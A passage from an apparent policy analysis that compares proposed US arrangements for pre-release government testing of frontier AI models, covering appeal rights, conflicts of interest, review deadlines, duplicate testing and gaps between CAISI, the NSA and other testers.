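The FRONTIER Act would produce the most public information, although most of it would come from developers in redacted form. None of the proposals requires CAISI to publish its results. The FRONTIER Act would also provide the most accountability for a decision to stop a release, because it requires written reasons and allows a court challenge. The federation's plan would provide no way to appeal the NSA director's label.

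Every arrangement leaves someone with a conflict of interest. An outside assessor might notice if the NSA used a biased benchmark, but the assessor's sponsors in the defense department could decide whether to tell anyone else. Under the House bill, the Commerce Department would still have an interest in exports, and private auditors would want to keep their clients.

Mandatory NSA reviews could delay a model by up to 60 days. OpenAI's plan and the Gottheimer bill both limit delay by allowing release if the government misses its deadline. This keeps an agency from stalling, but a dangerous model could be released untested if the agency is too busy. A safer rule would give the agency one short extension and require it to tell Congress whenever a model is released before testing is finished.

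Duplicate testing is partly useful, because a second laboratory might catch a chance error in a short benchmark. But a large developer could soon have to prepare the same model for CAISI, the NSA, a licensed auditor and Britain's institute, each with its own security rules. Sharing one secure copy of the model and one set of records would save much of that work, and the testers could still reach different conclusions.

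Gaps between agencies are more dangerous than duplication, because nobody may notice them. If Osprey had scored just below the hacking threshold, the NSA director would have had no reason to label it, and the worrying but uncertain biological result would have stayed with CAISI. Only the House bill would routinely show both findings to the same people, and they could only warn others.
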